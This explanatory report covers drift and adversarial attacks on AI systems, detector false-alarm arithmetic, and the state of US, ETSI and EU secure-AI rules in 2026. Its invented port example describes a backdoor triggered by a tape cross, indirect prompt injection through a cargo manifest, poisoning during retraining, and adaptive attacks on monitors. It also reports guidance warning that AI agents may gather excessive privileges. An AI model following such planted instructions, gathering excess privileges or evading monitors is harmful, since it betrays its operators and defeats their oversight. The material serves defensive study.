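# Secure-by-design AI systems and the detection of performance drift and adversarial attacks

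## How AI systems degrade and how they are attacked

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples rather than programmed rules, so its reliability depends on how closely the cases it handles in use resemble those examples. New cases can differ because the world changes, which engineers call drift, or because someone deliberately feeds the model misleading material, which they call an attack. Either way, the model usually keeps producing answers in the same format and at the same speed, so ordinary use may not reveal that the answers have got worse.

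Under a secure-by-design approach, developers treat security as a requirement from the first design decision through the whole life of an AI system, instead of adding it after release. This approach goes together with instrumentation, meaning the logs, measurements and alarms that show operators how a system behaves. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for both in safety-critical uses. It is less clear whether the two help each other, because a system that withstands change and attack is not necessarily better at reporting them.

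### An invented example: cargo scans at a port

In this invented example, a container port buys an image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, to screen X-ray scans of cargo. The supplier trained it on 400,000 old scans that inspectors had marked "prohibited" or "clear". The classifier gives each new scan a score between 0 and 1, and the port opens every container whose scan scores above 0.5.

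Those 400,000 scans are a sample from the training distribution, which describes what scans looked like, how often contraband turned up and which appearances went with it at that port, in those years and with those machines. The model produces its confidence score in the same calculation as its answer, so the score also depends on that archive, and 0.98 does not necessarily mean a 98% chance of contraband. A scan unlike anything in the archive still gets a score, which may be high.

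Engineers call such a scan an out-of-distribution input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the problem with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside the conditions that the designers specified. A rare European sign falls within them, but the training images contain too few examples of it. The model may also have failed to learn some signs that the data did cover, because of how its developers trained it. A check that measures distance from the training data has a fair chance of flagging the Chinese sign, but very little chance of flagging a sign that the data covered and the model failed to learn.

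### How the data shift

Write X for a scan and Y for the correct answer. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) is how often each kind of scan occurs, P(Y) is how often containers hold prohibited goods, and P(Y|X) is the chance that a container with a given scan holds them. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which of these quantities changes.

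In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the port installs new scanners that produce grainier images, but a rifle in a grainy image is still a rifle. Hodge and colleagues mention some mundane causes: cameras that begin to blur, sensor mountings that wear and vibrate, and a temperature module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, if police close a land route and smugglers turn to the port, contraband might go from one container in 10,000 to one in 1,000, while each kind of contraband looks the same as before. The classifier still catches the same share of contraband, so the number of contraband containers it misses rises tenfold. Its scores are now too low because they still reflect the old frequency.

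Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. For example, suppose customs bans a type of battery that was legal last week. The scans look the same as before, but the correct label for some of them has changed. A monitor that uses only the scans cannot detect this, so someone has to supply new correct labels. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* ranks concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(Y|X) is what a classifier is trained to estimate.

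Researchers can create each kind of drift for a test. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) produces covariate drift by adding blur, noise or a change of style to images while keeping the labels the same. For concept drift, it keeps the images the same and swaps labels with a probability α that increases over time. A real port would seldom see either kind of drift alone, since new scanners may well arrive in the same month as a new trade agreement.

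Terminology varies between authors. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial data streams, uses "concept drift" for changes in general, "real" drift for a change in P(Y|X), and "virtual" drift for a covariate shift. It also classifies changes by how they unfold over time. Drift would be abrupt if the port swapped all its scanners overnight, and gradual if old and new machines ran side by side for a year. An X-ray tube that fades a little every day produces incremental drift. The Christmas trade produces recurrent drift each winter, so a monitor that compares December with October will raise a false alarm every year.

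### How people attack models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

An adversarial input is one that someone designs to make a trained model err. The taxonomy calls this tactic evasion. An attacker who knows the model's internals can calculate which small changes to the pixels affect the score most, and apply them until the model's answer changes. Without that knowledge, an attacker can send queries and study the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At the port, a smuggler might arrange metal sheets around a weapon so that the classifier scores it as machine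 parts. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among them, researchers found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made simply by cropping, masking or blurring images.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data. Some poisoning degrades the model overall, while targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen cases. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, gives attackers another chance to tamper with the data. NIST cites attack detectors in industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings to account for slow changes in the plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can train the detector to miss the real attack later. The port would run a similar risk if it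 retrained its model every month on whatever shippers had sent through.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose an attacker adds scans to the training archive that show a small cross of metal tape on the container wall, all labelled "clear". The classifier learns to associate the cross with "clear" and behaves normally on everything else, so testing it on ordinary scans does not reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs either some control over both the training data and the later cargo, or access to the model itself. A dishonest supplier could sell the port a classifier that already contains a backdoor, and researchers have shown that some backdoors survive further training by the buyer.

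Prompt injection works because language models read instructions and data as one stream of text. Suppose the port adds an assistant that reads cargo manifests and recommends which containers to release. A shipper could hide an instruction in a manifest telling the assistant to recommend release, and the assistant might follow it. The taxonomy calls this an indirect injection because the instruction arrives in a document from a third party. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged that no existing mitigation fully protected against indirect injection, and suggested that designers plan for it wherever a model reads untrusted text.

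### What separates an attack from drift

Attacks differ from drift because a person chooses the change. An ageing X-ray tube degrades a port's scans whether or not anyone is checking them, but a smuggler who learns that the port tracks average brightness can avoid changing it. Security researchers call an attack designed to get around a known defence an adaptive attack. A detector that has been exposed only to ordinary drift is untested against such attacks.

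How hard an attack is to detect depends on the attacker's goal. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard performance metrics because they fall so far. Poisoning that makes a screening model clear one shipper's containers barely changes the averages. Theft of a model or its training data, which their taxonomy also covers, need not make any of the model's answers worse.

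Degradation and attacks can also leave similar traces. A scan may be blurred because the detector plate is dirty or because someone wanted it blurred. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), another NIST report, puts functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended, under a separate heading from security monitoring, which checks for vulnerability to attack and misuse. That is a sensible way to divide work between teams, but an alarm does not show which kind of problem caused it, and a port that files every odd scan under maintenance will miss some attacks.

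### Robustness, resilience and detection

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under varied circumstances, and resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. In the port example, the classifier is robust to the grainier scanners if it makes no more mistakes after the port installs them than it did before. If it does make more mistakes, but the port switches to manual inspection, limits the harm and has a corrected model running within a week, the system as a whole is resilient. Detection is a separate matter of whether anyone at the port learns that the images have changed or that the errors have risen.

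A system can have robustness, detection or resilience without the other two. A robust classifier may tolerate the grain in images from new scanners so well that its error rate doesn't reveal the change. This is harmless until the grain becomes worse than the classifier can handle. A sensitive alarm may go off all day while the classifier keeps failing. Resilience depends more heavily on detection, since staff can hardly switch to manual inspection for a problem that nobody has noticed. However, some safeguards, such as opening a few containers at random every day, work without an alarm.

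Detectors can sit at several points between the training archive and the opened container.

| Position | What it would check at the port | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old scans with odd features or suspicious labels | Poison that resembles normal scans; anything after training |
| Inputs | Whether a new scan resembles the archive | Concept drift; attacks that stay close to normal scans |
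| Internal states | Unusual patterns of activity inside the model | Attacks built with the check in mind |
| Outputs | The share of containers flagged; the confidence of each answer | Errors made with high confidence |
| Later outcomes | What inspectors found when they opened containers | Whatever was in the containers nobody opened |

Later outcomes are the only data that can show whether the classifier was right, and they are the hardest to obtain. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that correct labels for deployed systems are often late, expensive or never available. Because the port mostly opens containers the classifier has flagged, it learns about false alarms but rarely about misses.

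A detector's design matters as well as its position. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a "filter", which is part of the model, from a "wrapper", a second algorithm around it. A filter is more efficient, but its quality depends on that of the model it monitors. A wrapper provides an independent check, though designers often have to build it for one specific model.

### What a detector's score means when attacks are rare

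Most detectors produce a score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect.

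None of these numbers answers the question that an operator has when the alarm rings, which is how likely it is that the alarm is real. That depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a whole network of ports sends the classifier 1,000,000 scans a day, of which 100 are attacks, and that a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 90 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal scans, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real, known as precision, is

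90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9%.

If each alarm took five minutes to check, staff would spend about 840 hours a day on them. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because precision would still be only 1% even if the detector caught all 100 attacks. For half the alarms to be real at 90% detection, the network would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 11,000 normal scans.

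Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how effective an intrusion detector can be. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, added that the false-alarm rate an operator needs may sometimes be too low to achieve.

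Recent measurements on language-model systems fit the arithmetic. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector that ranked injections above harmless text almost perfectly. Its precision was 0.893 with 90 harmless inputs for every 10 injections, but the same detector's precision would be 0.070 with 999 harmless inputs for every injection. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors meant to flag when an attacker has taken over an agent, a language model that acts through software tools. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, yet when 2% of cases were attacks it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the kind of normal case. At the same 2% attack rate, it was 0.117 against ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 against harder ones, so a precision figure means little without a description of the normal cases.

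For this reason, some researchers no longer use AUROC as the main score. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) treats ranking inputs and deciding whether to allow or block them as separate problems, and evaluates the decision at low false-alarm rates. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a deployed detector sees mostly harmless material. This is an improvement, but a 1% rate produced the 9,999 false alarms in the example above.

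Averages don't show how much harm a missed attack can do. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) focuses on cases where a detector gives a real attack a low probability and the rest of the system treats that score as evidence of safety. This may be worse than having no check at all.

The base-rate problem is milder for drift monitors, because they usually test a day or a week of data at once instead of a single scan. One daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate gives three or four false alarms a year. A port that ran 200 such tests, one for each measurement it logs, would get about two false alarms a day.

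A second check can remove many of the first one's false alarms. If every alarm in the scanning example went to another detector with the same two rates, and the two made errors independently, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to 45%, but 19 attacks a day would be missed instead of 10. The errors may not be independent, however. A harmless scan that triggers one detector may well trigger the other for the same reason, and an attacker can design attacks to evade both. Vassilev and colleagues warn of a similar problem in language-model systems, where the models that screen inputs and outputs may fail on the same cases as the model they monitor.

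## What governments and standards bodies mean by secure-by-design AI

Official texts on secure AI deal mostly with who has to plan for attacks, who keeps the logs, and who, if anyone, has to read them. They include some advice that is much older than machine learning, but they do not specify what false-alarm rate an operator should aim for or what share of attacks a detector should catch.

### From design principles to supplier responsibility

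In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a paper on how to stop people who share a computer from reading or changing one another's files. Nobody at the time had a general method for building a large system without security flaws, so they offered eight design principles drawn from experience. "Least privilege" means that a program gets only the permissions it needs. "Fail-safe defaults" means that the system refuses access unless a rule allows it. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every request, including those from users it has already let in.

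Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed compromise recording, an idea from physical security that they thought fitted computers only imperfectly. The idea is that a reliable record of a break-in can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism that prevents it. They doubted this because an intruder in a computer can also rewrite its records. A similar doubt applies to drift monitors, which compare new data with reference data, a trusted sample of normal inputs. An attacker who can tamper with the sample can make an attack look normal.

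The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a public campaign for secure design in April 2023, together with other US agencies and partners from six countries. It mainly argued that suppliers should take responsibility for their customers' security. A hospital that buys software can install patches, but only the supplier can remove a flaw once for every customer. CISA also asked suppliers to treat instrumentation as part of the product by providing good audit logs at no extra charge. In May 2024 it invited companies to sign a voluntary pledge with seven goals, one of which was to help customers gather evidence of intrusions.

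CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) reports that some people praised CISA for getting the industry to agree on shared principles, while others saw the commitments as a "pinky promise" in place of regulation.

In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the secure-by-design approach to AI in their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from more than a dozen other countries endorsed. The voluntary guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The section on operation recommends that providers measure a model's outputs and performance to detect sudden and gradual changes, whether from an intrusion or natural drift. It also suggests logging inputs and possibly checking for out-of-distribution and adversarial ones.

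Making suppliers responsible works better for software flaws than for drift. A flaw in a cargo classifier is present at every port that buys the classifier, but a fading X-ray tube affects only one port, and the supplier can't see the change unless that port sends it data. Rules on detecting drift therefore have to assign some of the work to the operator.

### What the AI Action Plan asks for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, says AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be "secure-by-design, robust, and resilient". It says these systems should also be "instrumented to detect performance shifts" and should warn of possible attacks, such as poisoned data and adversarial inputs. The White House did not explain whether robustness and resilience would help with detection, or whether operators would have to pay for detection separately.

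The plan does not define "secure-by-design" either, and CyberScoop noted that it leaves open which systems count as safety-critical or as homeland security applications. It proposes no new spending, although it acknowledges that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, asked CyberScoop why the plan had no separate pillar for security and trust. The White House summary page lists secure-by-design AI under infrastructure, next to power grids and data centres.

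The plan also recommends that DHS set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. DHS should also issue guidance to companies on fixing and responding to weaknesses specific to AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, should publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended and resists attack. Other recommendations would add AI to the playbooks agencies follow after a cyber incident.

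Most of these actions concern sharing warnings and responding to incidents. None directs anyone to install a monitor in a safety-critical system or check for one, though the assurance standard might do so for intelligence agencies.

Some security researchers still welcomed the approach. In a collection of reactions by IAPS, an AI policy think tank, Shaun Ee called the government's encouragement of secure-by-design systems for critical infrastructure promising. Ee argued that developers have to get security right from the start, because the makers of traditional software spent years putting features first.

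### What agencies had carried out by December 2026

The broadest review of the plan's progress, Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counted 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026, the government had completed a public output for 7 and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and the reviewers could not verify the remaining 33 from public records. They found the record strongest where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. A published document is weak evidence that instrumentation exists inside working systems.

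Existing information-sharing centres pass threat warnings among companies in one sector, such as water or finance, and between those companies and the government. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out that the proposed AI centre, the AI-ISAC, would be the first for a technology instead of a sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, described it as "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still calling for information-sharing mechanisms for the AI sector. The Wilson Center's review does not mention the AI-ISAC.

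On 12 November the president's AI task force discussed national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. CNA added that a 2015 law protecting companies that share such information was due to expire in December. None of these accounts suggests that the centre had opened. CISA's role was also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, reported that public discussions of the task force had left the agency out. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

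In July 2026 the government did launch a different hub, Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a way to coordinate the checking and repair of software flaws that AI models discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* gives the hub's legal basis as Executive Order 14409 and describes participation as voluntary. Gold Eagle could help a port fix a flaw in its database software, but it would do little if the port's classifier had learned from poisoned scans, because patching code would not correct what the classifier had learned.

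**Guidance from DHS.** CISA and partner agencies in the US and abroad have published advice on AI agents. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, the agencies warn that agents may gather excessive privileges and obscure the record of events. They advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. The plan called for guidance on repairing AI systems and responding to attacks on them. The agencies' advice covers part of this, but it is mainly about adopting agents cautiously.

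The assurance standard was to come under Intelligence Community Directive 505, the spy agencies' general policy on AI, which dates from January 2025 according to ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025). ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no standard beside the directive, but this is weak evidence that none was issued, because ODNI no longer updates the page and a standard could be classified. In March 2026 ODNI was still developing a policy framework and standards to speed up AI adoption for cybersecurity and other uses, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

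A newer order may supersede the standard. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to write a joint strategy on AI assurance with "baseline AI security practices" and submit it for review before publication. That period ended in early October, so the strategy may exist without being public. The memorandum also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance", but it is unclear whether that includes Directive 505.

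The memorandum contains the definitions that the Action Plan lacks, at least for national security systems. Its definition of robustness is close to NIST's but adds "including outside intended operating conditions". Read strictly, this is very demanding, since a European traffic-sign detector would have to cope with Chinese signs. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be robust and controllable, which makes the ability to monitor a binding design requirement.

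The term "AI incident response" includes detecting "intentional or unintentional performance degradation", so it covers both attacks and drift, but none of the instructions in the memorandum's public text use it. The definition of AI security covers work "from design through deployment", which leaves it unclear whether that work continues while a system is in use.

Agencies have done more about attacks that use AI than about attacks on AI. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) argued that the White House's response to security vulnerabilities had departed from the AI Action Plan and added to market uncertainty.

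### What the European standard requires

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has a more detailed text. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles covering a model from design to disposal. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

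ETSI assigns duties to three main groups. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators run it on their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians control the data. In the port example, the classifier's supplier is the Developer and the port is the System Operator. The port would also become a Developer if it adapted the model.

The wording matters a great deal, because "shall" marks a requirement in ETSI's documents and "should" marks a recommendation. These are the provisions that bear most directly on withstanding and detecting trouble:

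| Provision | Who acts | What they do | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers, System Operators | Design the system to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failure | Shall |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, Data Custodians, System Operators | Check and clean data and inputs, and repeat this when revising the model after feedback or continuous learning | Shall |
| 5.2.2-5 | Developers, System Operators | Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery | Shall |
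| 5.4.2-1 | System Operators | Log what the system and its users do | Shall |
| 5.4.2-2 | System Operators | Analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, including from drift or poisoning | Should |
| 5.4.2-3 | Developers, System Operators | Monitor the model's internal states where this could help security | Should |
| 5.4.2-4 | Developers, System Operators | Track performance in order to detect sudden or gradual changes | Should |

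A port could therefore meet every logging requirement without anyone looking at the logs until something had gone wrong. ETSI lists the purposes of logging as security compliance, incident investigation and vulnerability repair, all of which are possible after the event. The port would still need a tested incident plan, which is hard to use without some way of learning about incidents, but a phone call from a customs officer who had found a rifle in a cleared container would be enough to start it.

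ETSI also expects poisoned data to be discovered after training, "if at all", so it requires Developers to record where they got public training data and how they used it. It recommends recording the web address and date too. If someone later reports that a particular website served poisoned images in March, the Developer can check whether the model was trained on them. This is close to compromise recording, except that the Developer records where the data came from and relies on someone else to notice the compromise.

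Other requirements limit damage or make surprises less likely. Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file, for the model components they release, so that buyers can check that nobody has altered them. A hash does not reveal a backdoor that the supplier inserted before calculating it. System Operators must tell users before updating a model, which gives users a possible explanation if its behaviour then changes. NSPM-11 goes further by requiring national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

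### The EU AI Act and the American control overlays

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes some of ETSI's recommendations compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include some systems used in policing, border control, employment and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses it.

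Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. They must state the accuracy level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about whether this duty covers a particular attack.

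Article 72 requires a provider to monitor a system after selling it, actively collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies with the Act. ETSI only recommends this sort of analysis. The provider may depend on deployers for the data. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and generally to keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer will have little guidance on monitoring if the instructions barely cover it.

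Under Article 73 of the Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Because the deadline runs from awareness, a provider with poor monitoring could take a year to notice a failure and still report it on time.

None of these duties apply to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards for compliance were behind schedule.

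In the United States, NIST is working on something closer to a checklist. Its Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists five planned overlays. One is for generative assistants and one for predictive models, which would include the cargo classifier. Two cover agents, working alone or in groups, and the last is for developers. By 20 October 2026 NIST listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. (NIST's 2026 report on monitoring deployed AI, by Rao and colleagues, describes difficulties and sets no requirements.)

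The title follows an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), US agencies now have to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI". NIST renamed the overlays three weeks later but did not change its older documents. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but in new federal documents it covers any AI, including a model that sorts X-ray scans. Officials also use the term in speech. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* quotes the government's acting chief information security officer using it in October to describe a new working group on AI security governance. In the NIST catalogue, "SI" was already the code for controls on system and information integrity, such as SI-4, the control for system monitoring.

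Many controls in NIST's existing catalogue contain blanks that each organisation fills in, and the overlays could handle numbers the same way. For example, an organisation sets how often it must review its audit records and how quickly its staff must report suspected incidents. NIST doesn't decide whether a week is too long, but an auditor can check whether an agency that wrote "daily" reviews its records daily.

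### The texts side by side

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | What they must detect | Error rates or response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC and CISA guidelines (2023) | Voluntary | Mainly providers | Advice only: sudden and gradual changes, intrusions, drift | None |
| White House AI Action Plan | Policy recommendation | Nobody named for instrumentation | Advice only: performance shifts, poisoning, adversarial examples | None |
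| White House memorandum NSPM-11 | Binding on national security agencies | Agencies | No specific attack or drift; systems must allow monitoring and correction | None |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Developers, System Operators, Data Custodians | Advice only: anomalies, drift, poisoning, changes in performance | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Law; high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Providers, with help from deployers | Attacks "where appropriate"; failure to keep meeting the Act's requirements | Provider declares accuracy; Article 73 sets reporting deadlines |
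| NIST control overlays | In preparation | Federal agencies, and others that adopt them | Not settled | Not settled; the existing catalogue has blanks for users to fill |

### Flexible principles or testable requirements

Leaving the numbers out makes sense because no single false-alarm limit would suit every system. A rate that is harmless in a drift monitor that runs one test a day would overwhelm the staff behind a detector that checks every scan. ETSI's standard also has to cover everything from chatbots to image classifiers, and attackers change their methods faster than committees revise documents. ETSI lets System Operators weigh the cost of a control against the risk they are prepared to accept. Otherwise, a small water company might have to buy a monitor it has no staff to run.

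An assessor can hardly fail anyone against such wording. ETSI's central requirement is that a system should "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI doesn't specify which attacks or how often. If indirect prompt injection has no complete remedy, as Vassilev and colleagues judged, then an assistant that reads documents from strangers cannot meet the requirement as literally written. Under a looser reading, almost any supplier could claim to meet it. ETSI has published separate guidance on assessing conformity, but the standard itself contains no threshold. An assessor could much more easily check whether an operator reads its logs every day, but ETSI only recommends this.

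This makes the complaint stronger for detection than for design in general. An assessor can judge access rights, a recovery plan or a list of data sources by inspecting them, without any numbers. But a detector that misses most attacks, or raises so many alarms that staff ignore them, looks the same on paper as a good one.

Requiring operators to set their own limits and meet them would answer much of the objection to fixed limits. Article 15 already takes this approach for accuracy, and NIST's catalogue does so for review times by leaving blanks for operators to fill in. The port would write down how many alarms its staff can check in a day, how large a fall in accuracy it wants to catch, and how long that fall may go unnoticed. An assessor could slip altered scans into a normal week's traffic and compare the results with those figures. The test would cover only the alterations the assessor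 had thought of, and an adaptive attacker would look for others.

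## Whether robustness and resilience help detection, in proofs and experiments

The official texts do not settle whether robustness and resilience help detection, but researchers have studied parts of the question through proofs and experiments. Their results suggest that robustness helps an operator notice small, deliberate changes to an input but does little to reveal drift. Resilience helps mostly by supplying trusted data and correct labels.

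### Why robustness and resilience might help

An attacker has to change an input more to fool a robust model. If shifting each pixel of a cargo scan by 2 brightness levels out of 255 changes the classifier's answer from "prohibited" to "clear", no inspector at the port will see the difference. If the classifier keeps its answer for shifts of up to 8 levels, a successful attack has to alter the scan more, which leaves more for an inspector or a detector to find. This argument applies to small changes spread over an image. It hardly applies to a smuggler who leans a patterned metal sheet against a crate, because that change is already large and still looks like cargo.

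Steadier confidence scores should also make attacks easier to detect. Suppose the port sends every scan that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to an inspector. An attacker could lower the score of a container full of rifles to 0.01, so that nobody reviews it, or push harmless scans towards 0.5 until the inspectors can't keep up. Both attacks work poorly against a model whose scores barely change.

Resilient systems often contain spare components that do the same job in different ways, and disagreement between them is a sign of trouble even when the right answer is unknown. The port could compare its classifier's answers with those of a model trained on other scans. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) applies the idea to a single image classifier by flipping, blurring and compressing copies of an image and measuring how often the predicted label changes. These comparisons only help if the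 components fail on different inputs.

Finally, recovering a system requires a saved earlier version. To restore last month's classifier, the port needs protected copies of the classifier and the data that went with it. A drift monitor can use these data for reference, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the reference data are labelled. Hodge and colleagues describe how safety engineers keep a separate dataset for independent testers, which developers can't use for training, and record the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. A monitor can later use both the dataset and the record. This argument for a link between resilience and detection needs the fewest assumptions about how models behave. But protected data go out of date, and a reference sample from 2022 may make ordinary traffic in 2026 look abnormal.

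### Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that if computing time doesn't matter, detecting that someone has tampered with a scan is nearly as hard as classifying the tampered scan correctly.

The proof compares a plain classifier, which must label every input, with one that has a detector and may reject an input as suspicious. Let d(a, b) be the distance between inputs a and b, such as the largest change in any pixel. Let x be a scan whose correct label is y.

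- A plain classifier is robust on x at distance r if it gives the label y to every input within r of x.
- A classifier with a detector is robust on x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it y, and if it either rejects or labels as y every other input within ε of x.

The condition on x itself rules out a system that is "robust" because it rejects everything.

Tramèr's theorem is that anyone who has a classifier with a detector that is robust at distance ε can build a plain classifier that is robust at ε/2. The plain classifier handles an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

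1. Give x̂ to the system with the detector. If the system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the system with the detector is robust on x at ε, and that an attacker has moved x to x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. If the system accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead. By the triangle inequality,

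d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ also lies within ε of x, where the system gives no label except y. The plain classifier therefore returns y in every case, which completes the proof.

If the system with the detector is robust on 75% of scans at ε, the new classifier is robust on at least 75% at ε/2. It also makes no more mistakes on untampered scans than the original system, since it copies that system's label whenever that system accepts the scan. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

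The search makes the new classifier impractical. With ε equal to 8 brightness levels, each pixel can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, giving it nine possible values. A small scan of 100 by 100 pixels then has up to 9^10,000 candidates. Optimisation methods can search without trying every candidate, but they are not guaranteed to find an accepted input because the output of a neural network varies so irregularly.

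### Checking claims about detectors

Even so, the theorem can help check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Suppose a supplier claims 90% robustness at 8 brightness levels, with rejection allowed, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. If the claim is true, there must also be a plain classifier, though a slow one, with 90% robustness at 4 levels. When Tramèr wrote, the best plain classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that level.

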